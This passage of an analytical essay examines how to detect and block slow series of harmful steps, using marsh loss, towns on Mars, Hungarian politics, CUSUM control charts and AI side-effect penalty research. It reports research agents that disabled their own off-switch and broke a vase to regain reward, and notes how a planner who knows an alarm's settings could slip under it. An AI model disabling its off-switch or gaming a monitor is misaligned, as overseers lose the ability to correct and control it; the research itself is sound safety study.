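A reviewer who compares each year with the year before finds a loss of about 1 per cent every time. Comparison with a map from the first year shows a total loss of 400 hectares, but the sea took 150 of them and would take more even if all building stopped. The fairest comparison is with the bay as it would have been without any builders. It would have 850 hectares of marsh, so the builders are responsible for 250 hectares of the loss. Nobody can observe that bay, so the reviewer needs a model of the sea, which must also include any extra marsh that the sea drowned because of the builders' walls.

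Researchers who train AI agents face the same choice, and they can test each baseline in simulation. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act in whatever way earns it the most reward. If the reward doesn't mention a vase standing in the agent's path, the agent may walk straight through it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to prevent this by subtracting a penalty for changing the world:

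total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state has moved from the baseline, and β sets how much that matters. Their preferred d, relative reachability, is a measure of lost options. In a world without chance, the reachability of state y from state x is R(x; y) = γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount of at most 1. If y can't be reached at all, R is 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible states s:

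d(current; baseline) = (1/number of states) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

With γ = 1, a state counts as fully reachable however long it takes to get there, so the measure penalizes only irreversible steps. A veto-only mandate works the same way. On Mars, an empty planet would count as fully reachable even after forty towns had been built, because ships could still bring everybody home. With γ = 0.99 and one step for each launch opportunity, its reachability would fall from 1 to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The discounted measure therefore falls as a series of reversible steps makes the return longer. But it measures only how long the return takes, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, so a quick but ruinous return would still look easy.

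### Sushi, vases and crates

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in tiny grid worlds. In the first world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. In the second, the agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reports similar tests in five worlds.

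| Baseline | What it compares the present with | Where it failed | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world on the first day | Sushi | Took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Vase | Saved the vase, collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither | Left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe |

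The agent interfered with the sushi because an eaten dish counted as a lost option compared with the starting state, whoever ate it. It broke the vase because the vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it whole counted as a lasting change. Most versions of the inaction baseline failed in this second way. The versions that passed used γ = 1 and counted only losses. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so these versions gave it no penalty and the agent had nothing to offset.

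A third world tested the measure of change. The agent could push a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere recoverable. Neither push could be exactly undone, since the agent ended up on the other side of the box. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline was therefore at its maximum for both pushes, and the agent took the shorter route with all three baselines. Relative reachability gave the corner push a larger penalty, and the agent avoided it. A guardian that sorts acts only into reversible and irreversible likewise has trouble distinguishing breaking one vase from breaking a hundred.

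Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with goals. They gave the agent a set of extra goals, chosen at random, and penalised any action that changed how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best the agent could do at goal i after taking action a in state s. The method divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the goals, then multiplies it by a weight. When the weight was above 1, the agent was too cautious and never reached its destination.

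The full method, with the stepwise baseline, passed all five tests. Versions with a starting-state or an inaction baseline each failed at least one. Surprisingly, five random goals were enough, and they didn't have to include anything like "avoid side effects". If that held outside a grid world, a guardian could check whether a varied handful of projects was still possible, without knowing what people will want in a thousand years. It may not hold, because grid worlds are so small that most goals depend on the same few squares.

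### What the best baseline leaves out

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects, which matters a great deal for slow series. Suppose the agent puts an intact vase on a moving belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Nothing has broken when the agent acts, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes it on the belt, so the agent is never penalized. Both papers fix this by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing more, once with the latest action and once without it, and comparing the two futures.

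In one example, an agent can disable its own off-switch. With the discount that Turner and colleagues used in their tests, an agent that compared only one step ahead would receive a penalty of 1 for doing so, although the full loss was 250.

The stepwise baseline also includes everyone else's behaviour as part of the surroundings. This is right for a robot, which should let the person eat the sushi. On Mars, however, the fortieth applicant's baseline already includes the thirty-nine earlier towns, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding one more.

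That does less harm than it seems to, as long as somebody keeps a total. In the bay, a reviewer could ask each year how much marsh there would be if nobody had built that year. The answer is always 5 hectares more, which over 50 years adds up to the 250 hectares that the builders took. A model of half a century without builders would give the same result, but this way the reviewer needs to predict the sea only one year ahead. If the walls do their damage decades later, the reviewer has to look further ahead, as the AI agents did. An AI agent keeps such a total automatically because it subtracts every penalty from the same reward, but a guardian that checks each request and then closes the file keeps no total.

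Comparing a step with doing nothing can also excuse too much. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. A parcel company could similarly argue that replacing its clerks changes nothing because its rivals will automate anyway, and each of those rivals could truthfully argue the same.

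This is early work, and later research has added more warnings than solutions. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which built more complex test worlds, finds a drawback in every baseline and says that choosing the best one for training is an unsolved problem. It warns that the stepwise version may make agents passive when safety requires them to act. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, and that undoing one's own effects is sometimes desirable. European habitat law is consistent with the second point, since it requires states to compensate for the sites they damage. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, presents its own formal versions of the baselines as illustrations, not as tools for real problems.

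Researchers still use the stepwise baseline, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method of Turner and colleagues to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the system runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This is useful for a system whose mistakes can be repaired, but the total number of bad outcomes can keep growing. At a rate of one per hundred actions, 10,000 actions produce a hundred bad outcomes.

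### Alarms for slow drift

Factories have had a version of the guardian's problem for a century. The amount a bottle-filling machine dispenses always varies a little, and the manager wants to know when the average has moved. The usual tool, a Shewhart chart, triggers an alarm when a single measurement is more than three standard deviations from the normal average. The chart tests each measurement separately, much as a veto-only guardian judges each act separately.

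In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the evidence up. His cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score. For increases, Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, gives it as

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

where zₙ is how far measurement n lies above the normal average, in standard deviations. The allowance k is a small amount subtracted every time, so that ordinary variation pulls the score down towards zero. If the score would fall below zero, it restarts from there. The chart raises an alarm when the score passes a limit, h. A matching score watches for decreases.

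*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through an example in which the normal average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. After the seventh measurement, the average rises to about 56.5. None of the next eight measurements exceeds the Shewhart chart's upper limit of 65, so that chart gives no alarm. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM score rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, passing h and triggering an alarm at the twelfth measurement.

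The chapter also gives the average number of measurements before an alarm:

| Lasting rise in the average, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a rise of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster only for very large jumps, so factories often run both. A guardian could likewise check single acts for irreversibility and keep a running score of small losses.

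Collecting 38 measurements would take the guardian a little over three years with monthly figures and 38 years with annual ones, more than twice as long as Fidesz governed. These averages assume that the rise happens all at once and then stays constant. A loss that kept speeding up would set off the alarm sooner.

### Tuning the alarm

A guardian would have to watch many things. If it followed 1,000 separate series and got a figure for each one every month, a CUSUM with a false alarm every 465 measurements would produce about 26 false alarms a year. Raising the limit, h, would prevent most of them and delay detection by comparatively little. By an approximation that Bourazas gives, doubling h from 5 to 10 would lengthen the gap between false alarms from 465 to about 70,000 measurements, so the 1,000 series together would produce one about every six years. The chart would take about 125 measurements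 instead of 38 to detect a rise of half a standard deviation.

The allowance is harder to choose. The best value of k is half the rise one wants to catch. With that value, no other chart with the same rate of false alarms catches the rise faster on average. But the guardian has to pick the size of the rise in advance, and *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) notes that a poor choice can make the chart much worse at detecting a change. A planner who knew the settings could exploit this. On the same approximation, if losses rose by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the chart would raise an alarm about every 350 measurements, compared with 465 with no rise. The guardian could hardly tell the two apart, yet 350 such steps would add up to a loss of 35 standard deviations.

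To catch a series that slow, the guardian would also need a running total that never resets. Chance alone moves such a total further from zero over time, so a small drift takes a very long time to stand out. If the drift per step is a tenth of one step's standard deviation, the total takes 900 steps to reach three times the size expected from chance.

The standard figures also assume that each measurement is independent of the last, which is rarely true of societies. A recession or a war can affect several years in a row. Bourazas shows that a moderate correlation between neighbouring measurements (0.5) cuts the gap between false alarms from 200 measurements to 38. Statisticians can correct for this by modelling the correlation and charting what the model doesn't explain, but they need a long period of normal history to build the model. Hungary's twenty years of earlier democracy provide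 only twenty annual measurements.

Even a correct alarm may identify the wrong steps. The usual estimate of when a change began is the first measurement after the score was last at zero. In the textbook's example, that was the second measurement, but the average moved at the eighth. A guardian that used this rule to decide which applicants belonged to a series would have wrongly included six.

The normal average also has to stay fixed. A guardian that updated it every ten years would come to treat a slow loss as normal, as the year-by-year reviewer did with the marsh.

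After a factory repairs a machine, it can start the score at h/2, halfway to the alarm, instead of at zero, in case the repair didn't work. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, detecting a rise of half a standard deviation then takes 29 measurements instead of 38, while the gap between false alarms shrinks only from 465 measurements to 430. The same adjustment suits a country that has just undone a series. Recovered democracies often decline again, so a guardian watching Hungary would have good reason to start at h/2.

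### Counting options

All of this requires a number for each step, and in several of the cases nobody has one. Hectares and satellites are easy to count, but it is much harder to put the retirement age of judges, a media regulator and a bonus for the winning party on one scale and add them up.

Relative reachability is an attempt at such a scale, but it isn't practical. It compares every state with every other, so a grid world with 1,000 states has a million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states instead. They also note that people care about some states much more than others, so the average would need weights. They think an AI system could learn these from human feedback.

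Weights learned that way would settle in advance some of the questions a reflection period leaves open, and so would equal weights. If the guardian lists two futures for Mars, empty and settled, a step that rules out an empty Mars removes half the options. If the guardian instead lists an empty Mars and nine kinds of settlement, the same step removes a tenth.

The guardian must also decide whether to count gained options as well as lost ones. Relative reachability counts only losses, while Turner and colleagues penalise any change in what the agent can do, because an agent that avoids being switched off gains options. When they counted only decreases, their agent disabled its off-switch. A ruling party that makes itself harder to remove also gains options, so a guardian that looked only for losses in the party's own powers would miss this. Krakovna and colleagues reply that penalising gains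 can get in the way of desirable change, and a guardian that treated every new ability as a threat would object to vaccines. It could count only gains that make an actor harder to overrule, but then it would need a separate way to measure those.

A less ambitious approach is to name a few outcomes that must not happen and watch how close the world comes to them. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (Basir, 2026) proposes this for AI systems, because steps that each follow the rules can still lead to a forbidden state. The proposal is conceptual, with no evidence yet that anyone can measure the distance in a real institution. The approach would suit low orbit, where the CRASH Clock already does something similar. In Hungary, a guardian could have tracked how many votes the opposition needed to change the rules. That number is cruder than a measure of options, but it can be calculated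 from public law and election results.

### Who supplies the figures

The outsiders who found the patterns mostly used evidence that the people taking the steps could not easily alter. Marsh is visible in aerial photographs, tracking stations follow satellites, and Hungary had to publish its laws. Merger prices were harder to check because Wollmann had to rely on what companies disclosed.

For digital minds and delegation to AI, nearly all the figures would come from the companies that own the systems. These companies know how many copies they run and how many decisions they have automated, and they have reasons to keep both numbers private.

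Incomplete figures can greatly delay the alarm. Suppose the true loss is half a standard deviation per step and companies hide two fifths of it. The chart then registers a rise of 0.3 standard deviations, and by the same approximation as before, the average wait grows from 38 measurements to about 100. This delay arises when companies begin to hide more just as their losses begin to grow. If they hide the same fraction of every loss from the start, including the normal ones, the chart works as well as ever, because it measures change against normal variation, which shrinks in the same proportion.

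## Blocking a series, and the power it takes

Suppose the alarm alerts the guardian to the series of towns on Mars while people can still undo it. The guardian must then stop the series with only a veto.

### The case for vetoing the last step

Defenders of the veto-only mandate can argue that it is enough. Before the first step, people can restore the starting state because they are still in it. By the end of a jointly irreversible series, they can't restore it without unacceptable losses. So there must be a first step after which they can't. This point of no return is itself an irreversible step, because it removes the last acceptable way back. A guardian can stop the series by vetoing that step, without any new power.

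Suppose people would accept an evacuation of Mars that took up to ten years. Evacuating the 40,000 residents of eight towns would take four trips and under nine years. A ninth town would require a fifth trip, extending the evacuation to nearly eleven years, so the guardian vetoes it. The first eight applicants get their towns, and people can still evacuate Mars completely if they decide to.

The proof is sound for any fixed idea of acceptable cost, but it is hard to use. The ninth town, judged alone, is as easy to empty as the first. The guardian can call it irreversible only by counting the other eight, which is a series test that the mandate doesn't include. Defenders could reply that "irreversible" always meant irreversible given everything people have already done. That reading is reasonable but much broader, because other people's earlier acts could then make almost any act irreversible.

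The guardian also doesn't know which step is the last safe one. Suppose it thinks the point of no return is equally likely to be any step from the 6th to the 25th, and it will accept a 10 per cent risk of missing it. It must allow the seventh step and veto the eighth. If the point of no return hasn't already been passed, the chance that it is the eighth step is only one in 18, so the applicant can truthfully say that the veto is probably unnecessary. In Hungary, the point of no return depended on the size of a future majority, so even the range would have been a guess.

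By the time the guardian needs to use the veto, many people depend on the earlier steps. The 40,000 residents have relatives who want to join them and suppliers who want more customers, so the guardian has to refuse a town when more people want one than ever before.

The series can also pass the point of no return without another application. Once eight towns have filled all four trips, the next rise in their population makes the evacuation last more than ten years, and the guardian's veto doesn't cover births. The guardian could leave a margin by stopping at six towns, but their population would pass 40,000 in 29 years if it grew by 1 per cent a year.

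### Threats against tiny advances

A guardian must also deter people who would go ahead without permission. The economist Thomas Schelling studied the same problem between hostile governments. In *The Art of Commitment*, he describes a child whose parents have told him not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, stands up, wades without going deeper, then goes a little deeper. Each time he does almost exactly what his parents have just allowed, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Similarly, a country that has promised to defend a border won't start a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across, so an opponent can begin with an intrusion that small and slowly do more.

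Suppose someone builds the ninth town on Mars without asking. The guardian would have to use force against 5,000 settlers, and most people would think that out of proportion to one more town. The builders know this, so they may not believe the threat. If the guardian gives way, the next builder has a precedent.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, advises against tying a threat to one critical point, because it may be impossible to define the point clearly enough to convince anyone. He prefers a small penalty for every small step. Few governments would believe a donor that threatened to end all aid over some misused money, but they might believe one that threatened to cut aid slightly after each misuse. The first few cuts would also show that more would follow. A guardian could similarly charge each new town a larger deposit towards a future evacuation, but not if its only power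 is a veto.

Schelling also suggests that a country can gain from a reputation for sometimes reacting unreasonably, since opponents then take fewer chances. Such a reputation would work badly for a guardian. If it vetoed one town in ten at random, 36 of the forty would still go ahead, and the other four could fairly complain of arbitrary treatment.

His analysis fits a planner such as Fidesz better than forty applicants who have never met. Applicants with no shared plan would mostly obey a refusal, but the guardian would struggle to explain why it refused this town after approving the last one.

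### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn examined that difficulty for a single person in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). He imagined a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week the man may try out the settings. He may then turn the dial up by one and receive 10,000 dollars, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week it seems sensible to take the money. At 1,000 he has 10 million dollars and is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to be rid of the device.

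Quinn argues that the man should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains that this violates the usual theory of rational choice. At setting 300 the man still prefers 301 and can have it, so by that theory he should go on. Quinn thinks a reasonable plan still binds the man if he foresaw all the relevant facts when he made it.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that he needs a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives their example of someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second never matters, but the person has to stop in time, and any reasonable moment will do. On this view, the whole pattern of choices can be a mistake even if no single choice is. That may be right, but it doesn't help a guardian, which must give a reason for refusing a particular applicant.

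White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that Quinn's answer also fails to explain what went wrong if the man never made a plan and ended up at 1,000. White proposes that the man may take the next step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, whether or not he made one. This rule suits a guardian that discovers a series halfway through, when nobody has set a limit.

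To find the limit, White borrows a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson. The man should stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. If he can't rank some of the settings, he should compare settings that are further apart, such as every fiftieth. Suppose he prefers 300 to 0, 50, 100 and so on up to 250, but likes 350 less than one of them. He should stop at 300, with 3 million dollars. A guardian could similarly ask people to compare no towns with ten, twenty and thirty. If they would accept ten but would rather have none than twenty, the limit is ten. The guardian would then refuse the eleventh town, even though eleven towns are hardly worse than ten.

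The man with the dial gets both the money and the pain. On Mars the settlers would gain, while the loss would fall on everyone who wanted to keep the question open. The two groups would disagree about the limit, so somebody would have to set it for them. White's rule also stops applying when relevant circumstances change in ways nobody could reasonably have foreseen, which would happen many times over several centuries. A guardian should therefore be willing to move the limit when people learn something new, but not because an applicant points out that one more town makes almost no difference, since everyone knew that at the start.

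### Six remedies

Six changes to the mandate could help a guardian stop a series. The table applies each one to the company that bought anaesthesia practices across Texas and to the satellites in low orbit. Its percentages and periods are illustrative.

| Remedy | How it works | Anaesthetists in Texas | Satellites in low orbit | New power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series test | The guardian judges a step together with earlier and expected ones | It could have refused a later purchase because of the earlier ones | It could refuse the batch that brought debris to the threshold | To refuse a step that is reversible alone |
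| Total cap | Nobody may go above a maximum fixed in advance | No owner could have bought more than 30% of a city's practices | A limit of 72,000, one estimate of the safe number, would rule out Starmind | To set the limit and share out the room below it |
| Time window | The guardian adds up one applicant's steps over a set period | Three years would have covered about four purchases at a time | Five years would cover nearly all of one company's working satellites | To demand records of earlier steps |
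| Lapsing claims | An approval ends on a set date unless somebody renews it | The owner would have had to defend each purchase again | The fleet would shrink as satellites wore out | To end something that already exists |
| Rehearsed undoing | The applicant regularly proves that it can undo the step | The owner would have kept each practice ready for sale | The operator would bring down part of its fleet as a test | To order the applicant to act, and to inspect the result |
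| Ordered reversal | The guardian orders people to undo earlier steps | It could have broken up the company | Operators would have to bring down working satellites early | To compel people and pay for the work |

The series test already goes beyond the mandate, because the guardian would refuse acts that somebody could easily undo. But the guardian still only answers applicants yes or no, like an authority that judges projects "in combination" under the European habitat rules. The test needs a limit on how far ahead the guardian looks. A guardian that counted every town anyone might ever build would refuse the first one, whereas White's rule would allow all the towns that a reasonable plan included.

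A cap is easier to announce in advance and harder to dispute. But *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that capping a country's population could cause a "bank run", with people hurrying to move there before it is full. Companies might similarly rush to launch satellites they don't yet need. The guardian could avoid a rush by auctioning the places or sharing them out, but it would then be deciding who may own what. The post also notes that antitrust law, which MacAskill offers as a model for population limits, forbids unfair ways of becoming a monopoly but not monopoly itself. A guardian could copy that rule and limit only methods such as buying rivals, but fair growth could still lead to dominance.

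A time window is a series test that counts only recent steps. Applicants don't have to answer for purchases made decades ago, but anyone who takes the steps slowly enough can avoid the test, as merger windows show.

If claims lapse unless renewed, the guardian doesn't have to act in time to end them. This would have changed little in Hungary, where Fidesz would have renewed its own laws until 2026. It might have helped in Poland, where the new government couldn't repeal its predecessor's laws over the president's veto but could have let them expire. But the president could also have blocked the renewal of laws that protected people, so expiry dates help whoever wants fewer laws. On Mars, the guardian would only have to refuse a town's request to renew its permit, but 5,000 people would then have to leave their homes, though with long notice.

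A guardian that requires rehearsals is no longer veto-only in any sense, because it has to tell people to do something. A town on Mars might have to send everybody home once, or a parcel company might have to let human clerks decide its refunds for a week every year. Rehearsals would reveal steps that could no longer be undone, but passing them would be weak evidence that the whole series could be reversed. If 30 towns each emptied successfully in separate drills, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. At that rate, the chance of emptying 40 towns without a failure is about 1.5 per cent. Separate drills would also let every town use the same ships, which the towns couldn't do if they all had to evacuate at once. Only a drill of the whole evacuation would test whether the series was reversible, and that would cost almost as much as a real one.

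Ordered reversal is the only remedy that works after the guardian has missed the point of no return, and it is the hardest to use. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop somebody from acting, from "compellence", which aims to make them act. An order to stop is simple, but an order to go back must also specify how far and by when, because without a deadline people can put it off indefinitely. The guardian would have to choose a baseline, decide which towns to empty first, keep up the pressure until the residents complied, and convince them that it wouldn't ask for more.

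Even a guardian without this power might acquire it. Schelling remarks that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force when they can turn off the water and electricity. Supply flights help towns survive and grow, so a guardian with a broad series test could argue that each flight is part of the series and refuse it. After enough refusals the residents would have to leave, even though the guardian never ordered them to.

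### A guardian that fixes the future

That risk is part of a larger objection. Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, argues that it is quite normal for many small local choices to shift together and, within a few decades, they often add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. A bare veto is too weak to stop such a series of choices, but a guardian strong enough to stop it is alarming, because ordinary life produces these series all the time. Preventing all of them for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would amount to "world government".

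He also expects such a regime to change people. After centuries in which the guardian allowed little except discussion, many would come to see a static world as normal and even ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the regime might last forever. Stocker ends *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* with a similar worry, asking why people who could do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

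Defenders can answer the second part by reversing the default. If the regime ends unless two-thirds of voters renew it, a minority can end it but can't prolong it. The regime would be much less likely to become permanent, but as with any expiry date, it might end too soon. This rule wouldn't help if most people had come to love the static world.

They might answer the first part by telling the guardian to block only changes that nobody could undo, however much money and effort they used. But the guardian would then allow the forty towns on Mars, because very little short of extinction is irreversible by that standard.

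A better answer is for a guardian to apply the series test only to a short list of subjects, such as the settlement of space and the number of digital minds. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times. But the guardian would miss any series that nobody had thought to list, and handing work to AI would be hard to list because it runs through nearly every business. If the period lasts for centuries, a short list also doesn't meet Hanson's condition that change be slowed only for a limited time.

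### Three per cent a year

Goldstein and Salib make a similar objection about economic growth. At 3 per cent a year, output in 200 years would be roughly 360 times today's. They argue that such growth would cause radical change, so a 200-year reflection period meant to prepare for that change would first have to block it. No single year of growth looks irreversible, but 200 years of it would change the world more than forty towns on Mars would. If the guardian applied the series test to the whole economy, it would therefore have to stop growth almost completely. Growth of 1.5 per cent a year would still multiply output by about 20 over the 200 years. To keep output from more than doubling, the guardian would have to hold growth below 0.35 per cent a year.

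But growth can also make steps easier to undo. If the capacity of the ships to Mars also grew by 3 per cent a year, it would be 19 times as large after a century. The ships could then bring home all 200,000 residents of the forty towns in two trips, which take a little over four years. The point of no return would have moved away faster than the towns approached it. A richer world can also afford to restore more marshes and retrain more clerks. The guardian should therefore ask whether the means of undoing a series are growing as quickly as the series itself, and should not limit the growth of output. The means might still fall behind, since more ships don't make people willing to leave the place where they were born.

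Whether a guardian with a short list of bans would block growth depends on where growth comes from. Goldstein and Salib ask whether a reflection period would require bans on space settlement and AI development. If most future growth needed one of those, even a short list would stop most of it. If medicine, energy and ordinary software could sustain growth for two centuries, the list would block much less. Growth on one planet presumably has limits anyway. At 3 per cent a year for 10,000 years, output would multiply by a number with 129 digits, so growth would have to slow over that period with or without a guardian.

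Goldstein and Salib describe two versions of reflection that wouldn't restrict growth. In the first, reflection has been going on for centuries, because democracies and markets already revise people's views of what is valuable. They question what the proposal would add to this. Its supporters could answer that neither democracies nor markets reliably wait before making a permanent choice. In the second, a superintelligent AI does the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. Society would then be either required to obey its conclusions or free to ignore them. Goldstein and Salib consider obedience illiberal and doubt that an AI with strange conclusions would persuade many people.

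The Great Stagnation post argues that stopping growth would also damage reflection itself. People who can't get richer by producing more will compete over shares of a fixed total and use moral arguments as weapons. The post also claims that groups that misunderstand the world suffer for it in war and commerce, while bad ideas survive in universities. Its other example is Japan, which closed itself to foreigners for centuries and, as far as the author knows, made no great advance in that time. These examples are suggestive, but they aren't evidence, and the post admits that the proposal may not prohibit growth. The point about shares is the strongest, because a guardian that handed out places under a cap would be running that kind of contest.

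### The guardian's rulings and a chain of short pauses

A guardian's refusals are small steps too. Suppose that for 200 years it refuses every application to build a town on Mars. No single refusal is irreversible, but by the end there would be no shipyards for the journey, no doctors who had treated settlers and no voters whose relatives lived there. The option of settling Mars could be lost gradually, as Ithaca's passenger trains were. Someone other than the guardian would have to judge its rulings as a series, by comparing the world with how it was when the guardian took office.

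The guardian could also widen its own powers one ruling at a time. It might count the neighbouring towns in one case, likely future towns in the next and supply flights in a third, citing the previous ruling each time.

MacAskill hopes that small steps can also work in favour of reflection. In his example, leaders keep extending a one-month pause in AI development. He adds in the Forethought essay on bootstrapping that the leaders would have better AI advice for each decision than anyone has today. The reflection could finish within months or take thousands of years. It could also deepen, because leaders who reflected a little might realise they should reflect much more.

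Schelling explains why short pauses might be easier to agree on. Suppose two people would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did too. Whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they divide the money into many small payments and take turns, neither ever risks more than one payment, and each has a reason to keep the other's trust. Similarly, two rival countries could pause AI development for a month at a time if each could check what the other was doing. A cheat would gain one month's lead, which might be a lot if AI were improving very quickly.

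But a chain of pauses also looks like salami-slicing, because a public that would have rejected a ten-year pause might accept 120 pauses of one month each. White's rule suggests that a chain is good if leaders extend the pause because they have learned something they couldn't have foreseen in the first month. Leaders who reason only that one more month would do almost no harm are making the same mistake as the man with the dial. With each extension, leaders could therefore publish a statement of what people had learned since the last one. Somebody else would have to check it, because leaders who wanted to prolong the pause would be writing it themselves.
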